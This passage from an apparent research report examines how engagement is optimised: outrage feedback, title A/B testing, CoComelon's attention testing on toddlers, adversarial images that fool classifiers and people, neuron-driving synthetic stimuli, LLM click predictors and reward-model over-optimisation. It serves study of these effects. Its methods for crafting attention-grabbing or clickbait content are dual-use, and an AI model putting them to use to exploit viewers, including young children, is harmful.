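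Brady and colleagues then tested whether likes and shares for tweets expressing outrage predicted more outrage the next day, controlling for how much each person usually tweeted and how much feedback their other tweets received. When feedback for outrage doubled, outrage the next day rose by 2 to 3 percent. The effect for negative feelings in general was smaller in the first group and absent in the second, so the rise in outrage was not just a rise in general negativity.

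An effect of 2 to 3 percent is small, and the tweets alone can't prove that likes caused it, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed, then made 30 choices between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with instructions to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average, and people chose it more and more often, even if the feed they had just seen was entirely neutral. This shows that people can learn from likes what to post, but since participants were told to seek likes, it doesn't show how much people care about them in ordinary life.

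Outrage tends to get more engagement on real platforms. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, an earlier study by Brady and colleagues found that each word with both moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20 percent.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, studied when people post, not what they post. They took a model from research on rats pressing levers for food and fitted it to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. In the model, posting quickly takes effort, but waiting means going without likes, so people should post sooner when likes are plentiful. For about 70 percent of Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Their gaps between posts were about 18 percent, or some 8 hours,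 shorter when they had been getting more likes. In an experiment with 176 people who posted memes for 25 minutes, gaps were 11 percent longer when each post received 0 to 9 likes instead of 10 to 19.

More likes therefore bring more posts, but not necessarily better-targeted ones. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) found that a model combining learning with habit fitted data from 1,558 Twitter users better than Lindström and colleagues' model. The people who posted most often were also the most habitual, so much of the pool of content may come from people who aren't searching very hard. Professional creators, however, have a financial reason to study engagement figures and the tools to do it.

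### Testing titles on viewers and cartoons on toddlers

One of these tools, described in YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, lets a creator upload up to three titles, thumbnails (small preview pictures) or combinations of the two for one video. YouTube shows them to different viewers at the same time for up to two weeks, then shows everyone the version with the most watch time. Often there is no clear winner because the versions were too similar or too few people saw them, and YouTube then uses the first one the creator uploaded.

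YouTube says it judges titles by watch time instead of click-through rate because a good title should stop people from wasting their time on the wrong video. This should weed out titles that attract clicks from people who leave at once, but it doesn't protect against videos that people keep watching and later wish they hadn't. Many other companies' tools still choose titles by clicks. They often test one version after another, so a change in the audience can look like the effect of a better title.

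YouTube's tool doesn't accept videos made for children, but Moonbug Entertainment, which owns *CoComelon*, has its own methods. In 2021, people watched the show for 33 billion minutes, more than the Netflix hits *Squid Game* and *Bridgerton* combined. Time reported that a new episode came out on YouTube every Monday and that a team in London worked out within days what had held viewers. The writers then did more of what had worked and dropped what hadn't.

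Moonbug also tests episodes on children before release. MDLinx's *This top 10 kid's show actually hurts development*, which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, describes a small second screen, called the Distractatron, that plays dull everyday scenes beside the main one. The Fordham Ram adds that these scenes show adults doing household tasks, and that researchers note when a child looks away from the cartoon towards them. The test directly measures the cartoon's potency against footage of housework, in order to find the parts of an episode that fail to hold a toddler's attention.

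It is less clear whether the result is an attention exploit. The usual test is whether people would endorse the result on reflection, and we can't ask a two-year-old. The American Academy of Pediatrics says child development experts have criticised *CoComelon* for its fast pace and for features that capture and hold attention. But Net Influencer quotes Uhls, a researcher whose centre at UCLA works with Moonbug, as saying that the evidence on whether such shows are addictive or harmful is "fairly inconclusive". *Time* also found child development experts who considered the show no worse than most children's television.

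Moonbug is not unusual in using such features. The Digital Wellness Lab cites a 2026 analysis that found attention-grabbing features in 39 percent of the videos young children watched, and a 2024 analysis that classed only 27 percent as slow-paced.

### What holds human creators back

Cost and delay are the most obvious limits. A *CoComelon* episode took 12 to 14 weeks to make, which the company considered fast. If staff get an idea for a new episode from Monday's figures, children will see it about three months later. Moonbug can make many episodes at once, but it can build one lesson on another only about four times a year. A generator that produced a passable episode in a day would remove most of this delay.

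Generating variants would not spare creators the wait for viewers' responses, since YouTube's test can take two weeks to compare three versions. As with Upworthy's headlines, more variants help little without more viewers or a good way to predict which variant will do best.

Human creators also hold back for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. They have tastes, and they would be ashamed to publish some things. Companies have brands to protect. In 2021 a former preschool teacher accused *CoComelon* of overstimulating children, and many parents vowed to turn it off. According to Moonbug (2026), it brought in the UCLA centre in 2023 to write learning principles, which it is now building into its preschool shows. Well-known companies are also easy to sue.

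Generative tools weaken these restraints but don't remove them. Someone who makes a cartoon by hand has to look at every scene, but someone who generates fifty cartoons in an afternoon may not watch any of them. An anonymous channel has little reputation to lose, and its owner can easily replace it if the platform removes it. The law still applies to the owner, but a regulator has to identify the owner before enforcing it.

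### Competition with generated content

Generated videos already reach very young children. A researcher whose lab asks parents for links to the YouTube videos their toddlers have watched told Brookings (2026) that AI-generated videos for children began to appear a year or two earlier. Computer-made cartoons had long been vacuous and mesmerising, but some of the new ones were nonsensical. The links show that children watched these videos, but not that the videos held their attention better than human-made cartoons would have.

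Weaker content can succeed on cost alone. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models creators who can make something by hand at cost *c* or with AI at a fraction *δ* of that cost. The AI version draws *v* times the engagement, where *v* may be above or below 1. If a handmade version would earn *R* and earnings are proportional to engagement, AI is the more profitable choice whenever

*vR* − *δc* > *R* − *c*

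Suppose a handmade video costs $1,000 to make and earns $1,200, while an AI version costs $50 and earns $600 because it draws half the engagement. The handmade video makes a profit of $200 and the AI version makes $550, so creators would switch even though the new videos were less engaging. For the price of one handmade video, they could also make 20 AI videos, see which did best, and make variations of it. That might eventually bring the average AI video up to the engagement of handmade ones.

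Platforms do little to favour people in this competition. YouTube requires creators to label realistic AI-generated content, but says the label doesn't limit a video's reach or its eligibility to earn money. Spotify likewise says it doesn't rank music lower because an artist has responsibly disclosed the use of AI. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) concludes from such policies that labelling alone doesn't change the rewards, so a generated video and a handmade one with the same watch time earn the same.

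Human creators may remain useful even if generators undercut them. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) models a platform that can buy content from people or generate it at almost no extra cost, and it assumes that the generator's output depends on what people make. If so, a platform that drove its human creators away would lose its source of new formats to imitate. That loss would matter less if a generator could find formats that hold attention and that no person has tried.

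## Do crafted stimuli beat the strongest natural ones?

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have compared existing images with images they designed for the purpose, usually to see which would activate a brain cell more strongly or change what a person reports seeing. Their methods come partly from research on the mistakes made by image classifiers, which are programs that label the object in a picture.

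### Two ways to make a classifier fail

A classifier that has mostly seen dogs photographed on grass may label a cat on a lawn as a dog. This is a natural error because nobody designed the photograph to fool the classifier. Anyone who wants more such photographs has to search a collection for them.

The alternative to selecting a natural stimulus is to craft one. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input an attacker designed to make a model err. In the best-known case, a classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after researchers added a pattern too faint for a standard image file to store.

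If clicking on an exploit counts as a reader's error, a recommender can only find natural errors. A generator crafts errors if its developers adjust its output to raise a response score. A generator that writes 300 headlines without feedback is more like a recommender, since it only enlarges the collection to search.

There is some reason to expect that crafted stimuli can cause errors in people too. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical argument that any classifier of complex inputs, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes mistakes on ordinary noise or natural variation. People do make such mistakes. But the argument doesn't imply that people and machines have the same weaknesses, or that anyone can find the human ones.

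### What one gradient step does

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of *n* = 150,528 numbers giving the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Suppose a classifier's "dog" score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and every weight is either *w* or −*w*. The gradient of the score is then the list of weights, and the sign of each weight shows whether to raise or lower the matching number. Changing every number in the right direction by a small amount *ε* raises the score by *εwn*.

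If each number instead changes by the same amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only *εw*√*n*. The crafted change moves it √*n* times as far, or 388 times.

Selection can't close that gap. The best of 29 billion random changes, one for every video on YouTube, would be about 6.6 times as strong as a typical one. It would move 50.9 percent of the numbers in the right direction, while the gradient step moves all of them.

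Real classifiers are not simple weighted sums, so the software takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Elsayed and colleagues did this to raise the probability that classifiers assigned to a chosen wrong label, while limiting how far any number could change from its original value.

The calculation exaggerates the advantage of crafted stimuli over real content, because photographs don't differ from each other by random noise. A photographer who moves closer to a dog changes thousands of pixels together, in a way that a dog detector responds to. But any collection is a tiny sample of the possible images. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, calculate that the number of possible colour images of just 100 by 100 pixels has more than 72,000 digits. Only an experiment can show whether much stronger images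 exist outside the collection.

### Images that drive neurons

A single neuron is a convenient target because an electrode can count how often it fires. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT matched an artificial neural network to neurons in V4, a middle stage of visual processing in monkeys. They used the network to synthesise images meant to make a chosen neuron fire strongly. These images made the neurons about 40 percent more active than natural images did, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*.

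The natural images were a weak baseline. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, describes the images as 640 greyscale pictures of computer-rendered objects, such as cars and chairs, on random backgrounds.

Ponce and colleagues generated pictures without a model of the neuron. Their generator turned a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. A monkey saw 40 such pictures, each for a tenth of a second, while an electrode recorded from its inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing. The software kept the ten lists that had produced the strongest responses, mixed and mutated lists to make 30 new ones, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

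They ran 46 of these experiments in six monkeys. The strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly in 25 of them, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in 24 of those. One recording site responded slightly more to photographs of an animal carer in a mask and gown, whom the monkeys saw every day.

A full search tries about 7,500 different synthetic pictures, while the natural sets contained between 108 and 2,550, so some of the synthetic pictures' lead could be the winner's curse. But when Ponce and colleagues retested one neuron two days later, showing each picture 10 to 12 times, synthetic pictures from the later rounds of the search still drew stronger responses than the natural ones.

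They also ran the search on units in an artificial neural network, where they could compare the results with more than 1.4 million photographs. Most of the evolved images activated their units more strongly than any of the photographs did, in one example by a factor of about 1.4.

A 40 percent lead over the best natural image means more when that image comes from a larger collection. If responses follow a normal distribution and the lead is measured from the average response, a pool of roughly 100,000 images would be enough to match a 40 percent lead over the best of 640. Matching the same lead over the best of 1.4 million would take about 200 billion images, seven times the number of videos on YouTube. A large pool of natural images might therefore do as well as the crafted stimuli did in MIT's monkeys. The result from the artificial network is harder for selection to match, but it concerns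 a unit in a computer program.

Later work from DiCarlo's laboratory found that the changes can be almost invisible. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) slightly altered ordinary photographs to raise the firing of one chosen site in the inferotemporal cortex. At three example sites, the strongest of 50 unaltered photographs produced 294, 223 and 164 spikes a second, and the altered versions averaged 514, 252 and 152. The average altered photograph therefore beat the best unaltered one at two of the three sites, by 75 percent at one of them. Each photograph needed its own alteration, and the model predicted that adding a single pattern to every photograph would have no effect overall.

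The search often fails, and its success depends on the generator. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) compared two generators side by side, one producing loose textures and the other realistic objects. The texture generator raised a neuron's firing in 74 percent of runs, and the object generator did so in 55 percent. In V1, the first stage of the visual cortex, the object generator failed in all ten runs, but in the inferotemporal cortex the two did about equally well. Requiring plausible content can therefore prevent the search from finding some strong stimuli.

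### Gains that exist only in the model

An optimiser searches for inputs that a model scores highly, and some of those high scores are errors. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimised image raised a model's predicted response in a face-processing area of the brain about four times as much as a photograph of a face did, but nobody measured a brain's response to the image. The model in the MIT study was nearly 90 percent accurate for natural images but about 54 percent for synthetic ones. The 2025 study of altered photographs also found that its model ranked the possible changes fairly well but overestimated their effects.

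A model that better predicts neurons' responses doesn't necessarily control them better. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests in which models that predicted these responses well still varied greatly in how well they could control them.

Even so, some model-designed images affect human brain activity. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that images designed from the average of four people's predicted responses had consistent effects across subjects in a brain scanner. *NeuroVolve* (2025) targeted the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and its images produced the predicted activation in people whose data the model had not used.

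The same kind of model can also select existing images. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* selected the 40 photographs out of 72,000 with the highest predicted response in a brain region, and also synthesised images for the same purpose. Both methods changed people's brain responses. An accurate predictor is therefore useful for recommending content as well as generating it.

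### Images that change what people report seeing

Three experiments tested whether crafted changes to a picture affect human judgement. This table gives the size of each change on the usual scale of 0 to 255 for each colour value.

| Experiment | Viewing time | Size of change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, 2018 | 63 or 71 milliseconds | 32 at most | Errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points |
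| Veerabadran and colleagues, 2023 | Unlimited | 2 to 16 at most | Choices shifted by 3 to 7 points |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023 | 200 milliseconds | About 20 on average | 60 percent named the intended animal (chance: 11 percent) |

Elsayed and colleagues designed each change to fool ten classifiers at once, after adding a blur that imitates the human eye. Their 38 participants glimpsed a picture and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, they also saw pictures with the same change flipped upside down, which would spoil the picture equally but no longer lined up with it. Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment of the same design and size, and put the rise in errors over this control at 4 to 9 points. People who could look as long as they liked generally still recognised the animal.

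Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. They showed nearly 1,200 people two versions of the same picture and asked which looked more like a cat, for example, often when the picture showed something else. People picked the version that the classifiers rated higher 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. People and classifiers do share a sensitivity to these changes, but participants had to choose between nearly identical pictures, and the result doesn't mean that anyone mistook the object for a cat.

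*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported much larger effects. Participants viewed altered images and chose among nine kinds of animal. When the changes were designed only to disrupt recognition, about 90 percent of answers were wrong. When they were designed to make participants see a particular animal, 60 percent of answers named that animal. Blending in part of a real photograph of the intended animal, with the same limit on the total change, had no effect. In follow-up tests, disruption was about as strong at any viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

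The changes were no larger on average than Elsayed and colleagues', so the difference probably comes from the model used to craft them. Gaziv and colleagues used classifiers trained on adversarial examples until tiny changes no longer fooled them. To change such a classifier's answer, the optimiser has to add something to the image that resembles the new animal. Changes crafted with an ordinary classifier hardly affected people.

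This makes the result harder to interpret. If the altered picture now has a visible snout and ears, a person who answers "dog" may be describing it correctly. Elsayed and colleagues raise the same problem, but argue that their changes were too small to alter what an unhurried person would see. A rise in a video's watch time is ambiguous in the same way.

Critics doubt that people and classifiers respond to images in similar ways. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that their agreement on adversarial images was weak and fell to near chance after controls for superficial cues such as colour. It tested earlier kinds of adversarial image, so it doesn't explain away Gaziv and colleagues' 60 percent.

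Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested classifiers trained, like Gaziv and colleagues', to resist adversarial examples. They generated 1,008 images on which two such classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be near half, because each choice could match only one of the two classifiers. A fairer test used 17 other classifiers that had no part in making the images. These agreed with people 67 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Such models are useful but imperfect substitutes for a person, and an optimiser can find the cases where their judgements differ from a person's.

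### Images tuned to be remembered

Memorability is closer to what an advertiser wants than a wrong animal label is. *GANalyze* (Goetschalckx et al., 2019) used a generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and found a way to change the numbers that raised the picture's predicted memorability. Tests confirmed that changing pictures this way affected how well people remembered them. One visible change was a larger main object, which a photographer could also have produced. *CogBlender* (2026) extends this kind of control to how pleasant or intense an image feels.

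*From Seeing to Remembering* (Dang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to five-second videos. Its system estimates how a video would activate 200 brain regions, then combines those estimates into a memorability score. The score had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human memory ratings for 297 test videos. A language model uses the score, along with advice on which regions contributed to it, to rewrite the prompt, and the generator makes another video. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the video with the best combination of memorability and faithfulness to the original request. In the paper's examples, the system added camera movement and emphasised expressive faces.

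A system that picks the video with the highest score is guaranteed to do well on its own measure, so that improvement is weak evidence. Dang and colleagues also report a user study in which people's memory improved. That is better evidence, though remembering a five-second clip is different from being unable to stop watching.

Other systems take their feedback from the viewer's brain. *MindPilot* (2026) records electrical activity through the scalp and uses it to refine images for that person, treating the brain as a black box with no gradient. In one test, the system used participants' brain signals to match an image they had in mind. A separate test on regulating emotion used viewers' ratings instead. A platform can't get brain signals from someone scrolling on a phone, so it would have to rely on behaviour.

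### From a neuron to a viewer

Ponce and colleagues' search didn't use a gradient, so being unable to compute one through a person doesn't rule out crafting stimuli for them. Getting enough feedback is harder. A full search shows 40 pictures in each of up to 250 rounds. That is up to 10,000 pictures, which takes under an hour at four pictures a second. Watching 10,000 one-minute videos would take one person 167 hours, or more than five months at an hour a day, and their tastes might change in that time.

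A platform can divide the work among its users. If it evolved a headline in the same way and showed each candidate about 3,569 times, the average for an Upworthy package, the search would take 36 million showings, a fifteenth of the total in the Upworthy archive. This is impractical for one news story but easy for a platform with a billion users. However, a search across many people finds what works on the average person, and the experiments on neurons don't show that anyone could find what works on a particular person from a few dozen noisy reactions.

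The shortcut is to optimise stimuli against a predictor, as developers do when they train a generator on predicted clicks. But gains measured only by a predictor's score, such as the fourfold gain in the predicted face response, can't be assumed to hold for viewers.

The difference between a momentary response and sustained attention is more serious. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) used a model to predict how strongly the brain would respond to each second of the first minute of 48 YouTube videos. They then compared these predictions with how often viewers replayed each second. After adjusting for people replaying some positions in a video more than others, the correlation was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero and no better than using loudness. The data exclude a correlation above about 0.14.

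A more flexible method that learned from the replay data did no better than a control that ignored the brain predictions and used only the average replay pattern of other videos. Both reached a correlation of 0.47. The method had learned where in a video people tend to replay, but nothing about the content of those moments.

This null result is limited because Sahu and Pandey tested predicted brain activity, not measured activity, and their model leaves out deep brain regions involved in reward. In earlier studies, measured brain activity could be used to forecast which songs or crowdfunding projects would succeed. Replays are also an imperfect measure of attention, since people may go back to catch a missed word. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that content that activates the visual brain more strongly will hold a viewer longer. The 60 percent effect on animal labels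 doesn't imply longer watch time either, because a person can misidentify an animal after a fifth of a second and still look away.

The method does carry over to attention. It uses repeated feedback from real responses to guide a generator to stimuli stronger than any in a sizeable natural collection. The size of its advantage for attention is unknown, partly because the natural images in these studies were easy to beat. Those photographs weren't taken to excite a monkey's neuron, whereas creators do make videos to hold attention.

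## Can a model predict what people will click?

A generator can write a million headlines for one story, but no publisher can test them all on readers. Upworthy showed each package 3,569 times on average, and testing a million headlines at that rate would take about 3.6 billion showings. According to Ye and colleagues, the whole site had only 2.35 billion between January 2013 and April 2015, including those outside any test. A predictor therefore has to discard almost all the candidates before testing, and if it gives a strong headline a low score, no reader will see it.

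### Asking a model and training it on clicks

The simplest way to predict clicks is to ask a language model which headline readers will click. Jung and An compared this with training the same model on records of real clicks. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of Upworthy headlines for the same article. Without that training, the model picked the headline with the higher click rate in 53.7 percent of pairs, barely better than chance. After training, it did so in 86.5 percent.

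Each training prompt listed up to eight lettered headlines that Upworthy had tested on one article and asked which one readers clicked most. The model answered by giving each letter a probability. The target for each letter was that headline's click rate divided by the sum of the click rates in the list. For the two Batman headlines, with click rates of 1.20 and 0.27 percent, the targets would be 82 and 18 percent. Training adjusted the model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the targets and its probabilities. The model therefore learned how much better one headline did than another, as well as which did best. It couldn't improve its score by learning which topics are popular, because every headline in a prompt belonged to the same article.

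Jung and An also tried fitting the raw counts of clicks and showings, with one term for the article's appeal and another for the headline's. This reached 87.4 percent, too small an improvement to rule out chance.

Jung and An trained the model on tests from before October 2014 and evaluated it on later ones. This matches a publisher's task, which is to predict results for headlines that nobody has tested yet. Upworthy's archive is public, so the model might already have been trained on the winning headlines. But when Jung and An gave it the first half of each of 600 headlines, it completed almost none of them correctly, and it reproduced winners no more often than losers.

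| Predictor | Correct on the 2,892 test pairs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Simple classifier using words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click shares | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click counts | 87.4% |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on clicks beat Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger frontier model from Anthropic, by 11 points. Better prompting made little difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 71.2 percent right even when each question came with ten similar pairs and their outcomes. More click data did help the small model, whose accuracy rose from 77.8 percent with a quarter of the training tests to 84.5 percent with half. Training on the full set took 43 minutes on one Apple computer, so any publisher with enough records of past tests could train such a model.

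Question marks are one reason for the gap. In the real tests, a headline with a question mark tended to lose to one without. Before training on clicks, the 8-billion-parameter model preferred question headlines, and Opus underestimated the penalty by more than half. After training, the smaller model estimated the penalty about right. Jung and An warn that someone could use such a model to optimise clickbait.

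### How much harder the real task is

The 86.5 percent figure applies to easy cases, since Jung and An used only the most clearly separated pair of headlines from each test. They also required a difference that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time, and a third of the later tests had no such pair. This rule makes sense for checking a predictor, because luck often decides which of two similar headlines wins. A publisher, however, has to choose among all its headlines.

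The click-trained models picked the best headline from a whole set 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Some of the misses are due to noise in the tests. If each set has four headlines and the predicted and measured click rates are normally distributed, this success rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between them.

A correlation of 0.5 is still useful. In the earlier example, headlines for one story had an average click rate of 1 percent and a spread of 0.3 points. Testing four headlines on readers gained about 0.27 points, and testing 16 gained 0.36. If the predictor were as accurate on machine-written headlines as on human ones, picking the top-scoring of 300 headlines would gain about 0.43 points without any live test.

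Text was much less informative about watch time. Jung and An used 3,000 pairs of videos that Kuaishou had inserted into people's feeds at random. The two videos in a pair were similar in length and had gone to the same viewer on the same day. The viewer had watched one to the end or for more than 18 seconds, but not the other. A model trained on such records picked the right video 56.2 percent of the time. On a subset of 1,000 pairs, Sonnet was right 53.5 percent of the time, or 59.4 percent when it was also given the viewer's recent watch history. The models used only captions, so a predictor that processes the video itself might do much better.

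Likes were easier to predict. The trained model was given the title, the category and a description of four frames for each of 200 new short videos, half from the top quarter in likes per view and half from the bottom quarter. It identified the correct quarter for 78 percent of the videos. Sonnet, given the same information, did so for 58 percent.

### Combining a prediction with live readers

A publisher doesn't have to choose between a predictor and a live test. Ye and colleagues designed LOLA, short for LLM-Assisted Online Learning Algorithm, to use both. It works as follows:

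1. A language model trained on past tests predicts each headline's click rate.
2. LOLA treats the prediction as if it came from 1,000 earlier showings, so a prediction of 2 percent counts as 20 clicks.
3. Before each new showing, it calculates two optimistic estimates for every headline. The live estimate uses only real clicks, and the combined estimate adds the imaginary ones.
4. It takes the lower of the two estimates for each headline and shows the headline for which this number is highest.
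5. It records whether the reader clicked and repeats the calculation.

Each estimate is the click rate so far plus a margin for uncertainty, 0.08 × √(ln *t*/*n*), where *t* is the number of showings for the whole story and *n* is the number for that headline, including any imaginary ones. A headline with few showings has a wide margin, so it is more likely to be tested further.

Suppose the model predicts 2 percent for headline A and 1.4 percent for headline B. After 500 showings each, A has 2 clicks and B has 7:

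| Headline | Real click rate | Live estimate | Combined estimate | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 1.34% | 2.01% | 1.34% |
| B | 1.4% | 2.34% | 1.94% | 1.94% |

LOLA shows B next. If it had used only the combined estimate, it would have kept showing A, because the model's mistaken prediction still outweighed the real clicks.

Ye and colleagues tested LOLA in simulations that drew clicks at random using the rates recorded in Upworthy's tests. They compared it with an A/B test that spends a fifth of the showings on finding a winner, with live learning that starts without predictions, and with following the model's prediction throughout. LOLA's gains in total clicks were:

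| Showings per headline | Over the A/B test | Over live learning alone | Over prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

With only 50 showings per headline, almost all of LOLA's advantage comes from the prediction, because there are too few clicks to learn from. With 1,000, there are enough clicks to correct the prediction's mistakes. A publisher with hundreds of machine-written headlines would show each one closer to 50 times than 1,000, and a predictor helps most when showings are few. Ye and colleagues suggest entering generated headlines in LOLA alongside human-written ones, but their simulations used only human-written ones.

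Ye and colleagues tried between 600 and 1,400 imaginary showings and chose 1,000 because it produced the most clicks on a separate set of tests. In this setting, a prediction was therefore roughly as informative as showing the headline to 1,000 readers.

### Simulated audiences

Some companies hope to replace live tests with tests on many different customers simulated by a language model. This would greatly help a generator, because it could test its output on millions of simulated people at little cost. *SimGym* (2026) reports that agents built from real shop traffic can reliably predict the results of A/B tests in online shops. Other validation studies from 2026 are less encouraging.

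Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past marketing tests at Amazon. For each test, they created 1,000 agents, each based on the profile of a customer who had taken part, and asked each agent whether that customer would click on each version of a banner or similar item. The simulated effects were far too large, with an average error several times the size of the typical real effect. Hut and Masoero conclude that the agents respond more decisively to small differences than people do.

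The simulation correctly predicted whether the new version would do better or worse in 70 percent of tests. The real effects were so small that repeating a live test would give a result in the same direction only about 69 percent of the time. Always predicting that the new version would do better would have been right in 57 percent of tests, and the simulation tended to favour the new version, which may explain some of its success. Hut and Masoero don't consider the 70 percent clear evidence that the simulation can tell good versions from bad ones.

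The researchers corrected the predicted effect sizes by running the simulation on the period before each test and comparing it with real customer behaviour to see how much it overestimated activity. On 16 tests, this reduced the squared error about 77-fold. But most of such an improvement can come from shrinking exaggerated effects towards zero, which doesn't help anyone choose between two banners.

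In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), also at Amazon, correctly predicted the direction of the result in 15 of 20 click tests. Their agents saw both versions side by side and rated each from 1 to 10. With three other ways of asking, accuracy was 40 to 45 percent. Random guessing would get 15 or more right about 2 percent of the time, and trying several formats on the same 20 tests makes a lucky result more likely. The researchers had also excluded tests with ambiguous results. When they replaced the profiles of very active customers with those of a more representative group, accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent.

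Using more personas doesn't necessarily improve predictions. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten personas with a single generic reader on Upworthy headlines, collecting the same number of scores from each. The panel ranked the headlines less accurately, as Jung and An report.

Simulated effects can be too small as well as too large. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) studied 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. The click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for the questions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, predicted a drop of 0.045 points, or 39 percent of the true effect. After the researchers used real click data to correct the predictions, their best estimate was a drop of 0.079 points, close enough to the true figure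 that chance could explain the difference.

Such a correction is valid only if the link between simulated and real responses stays the same for new content, which past tests can't prove. In one of Persson and colleagues' artificial examples, a correction learned from old versions estimated the effect of a new one at 0.58 when it was really 0.72. The problem is worse for a generator, since its purpose is to find content unlike anything people have tested.

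### What happens when a generator pushes too hard

Under the formula used above for 300 headlines, the top-scoring headline out of a million would raise the click rate from 1 to 1.73 percent. But this assumes that the predictor's correlation with real clicks holds for the most extreme headlines, and it has seen few or no examples of those.

In Upworthy's tests, headlines with digits won somewhat more often than those without. Suppose a predictor learns from human headlines with one or two numbers that numbers increase clicks. A generator trained on its scores might produce "7 doctors, 12 photos and 3 reasons 9 in 10 parents cried". The predictor would give this headline a top score, but readers would find it ridiculous and scroll past. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the predicted response keeps rising while the true response stalls or falls.

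Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained another reward model, the proxy, to imitate its judgments. They then optimised a language model against the proxy and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. This happened with both best-of-*n* selection and reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to produce high-scoring outputs.

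For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

gold gain = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). The gain is back to zero at e^(*α*/*β*), so it peaks only 37 percent of the way there. A developer who watches only the proxy score gets no warning of either point.

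A common safeguard is to penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model.

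Over-optimisation is a greater danger when training a generator than when using a recommender or choosing from a small batch of samples. Best-of-*n* selection can favour any one output only up to a limit, which also limits how often the predictor's strangest mistakes get through. Training has no such limit, so it can turn a rare mistake into the generator's usual output.

More data raises the limit on what a predictor can contribute, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied predictors that learn from *M* comparisons between pairs of outputs. They proved that in a simple model the true gain can't exceed

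*σ*√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *σ* is the spread, *K* is the divergence and *p* is the chance that any given output is relevant to the current request. The reasoning resembles that for best-of-*n* selection. Since *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* outputs and the predictor knows nothing about any others, it can't do better than finding the best of those 2*M*.

If every output is relevant, 5,000 comparisons limit the gain to 4.3 spreads and a billion limit it to 6.5. A platform with 200,000 times as much data as a small publisher would have a limit only 50 percent higher. The model understates the gain in one respect, because it assumes that the quality of one output reveals nothing about the quality of another, while real predictors learn general patterns such as the penalty for question marks. Even so, when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 judgments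 by a much larger model, the predicted pattern of growth explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the gains.

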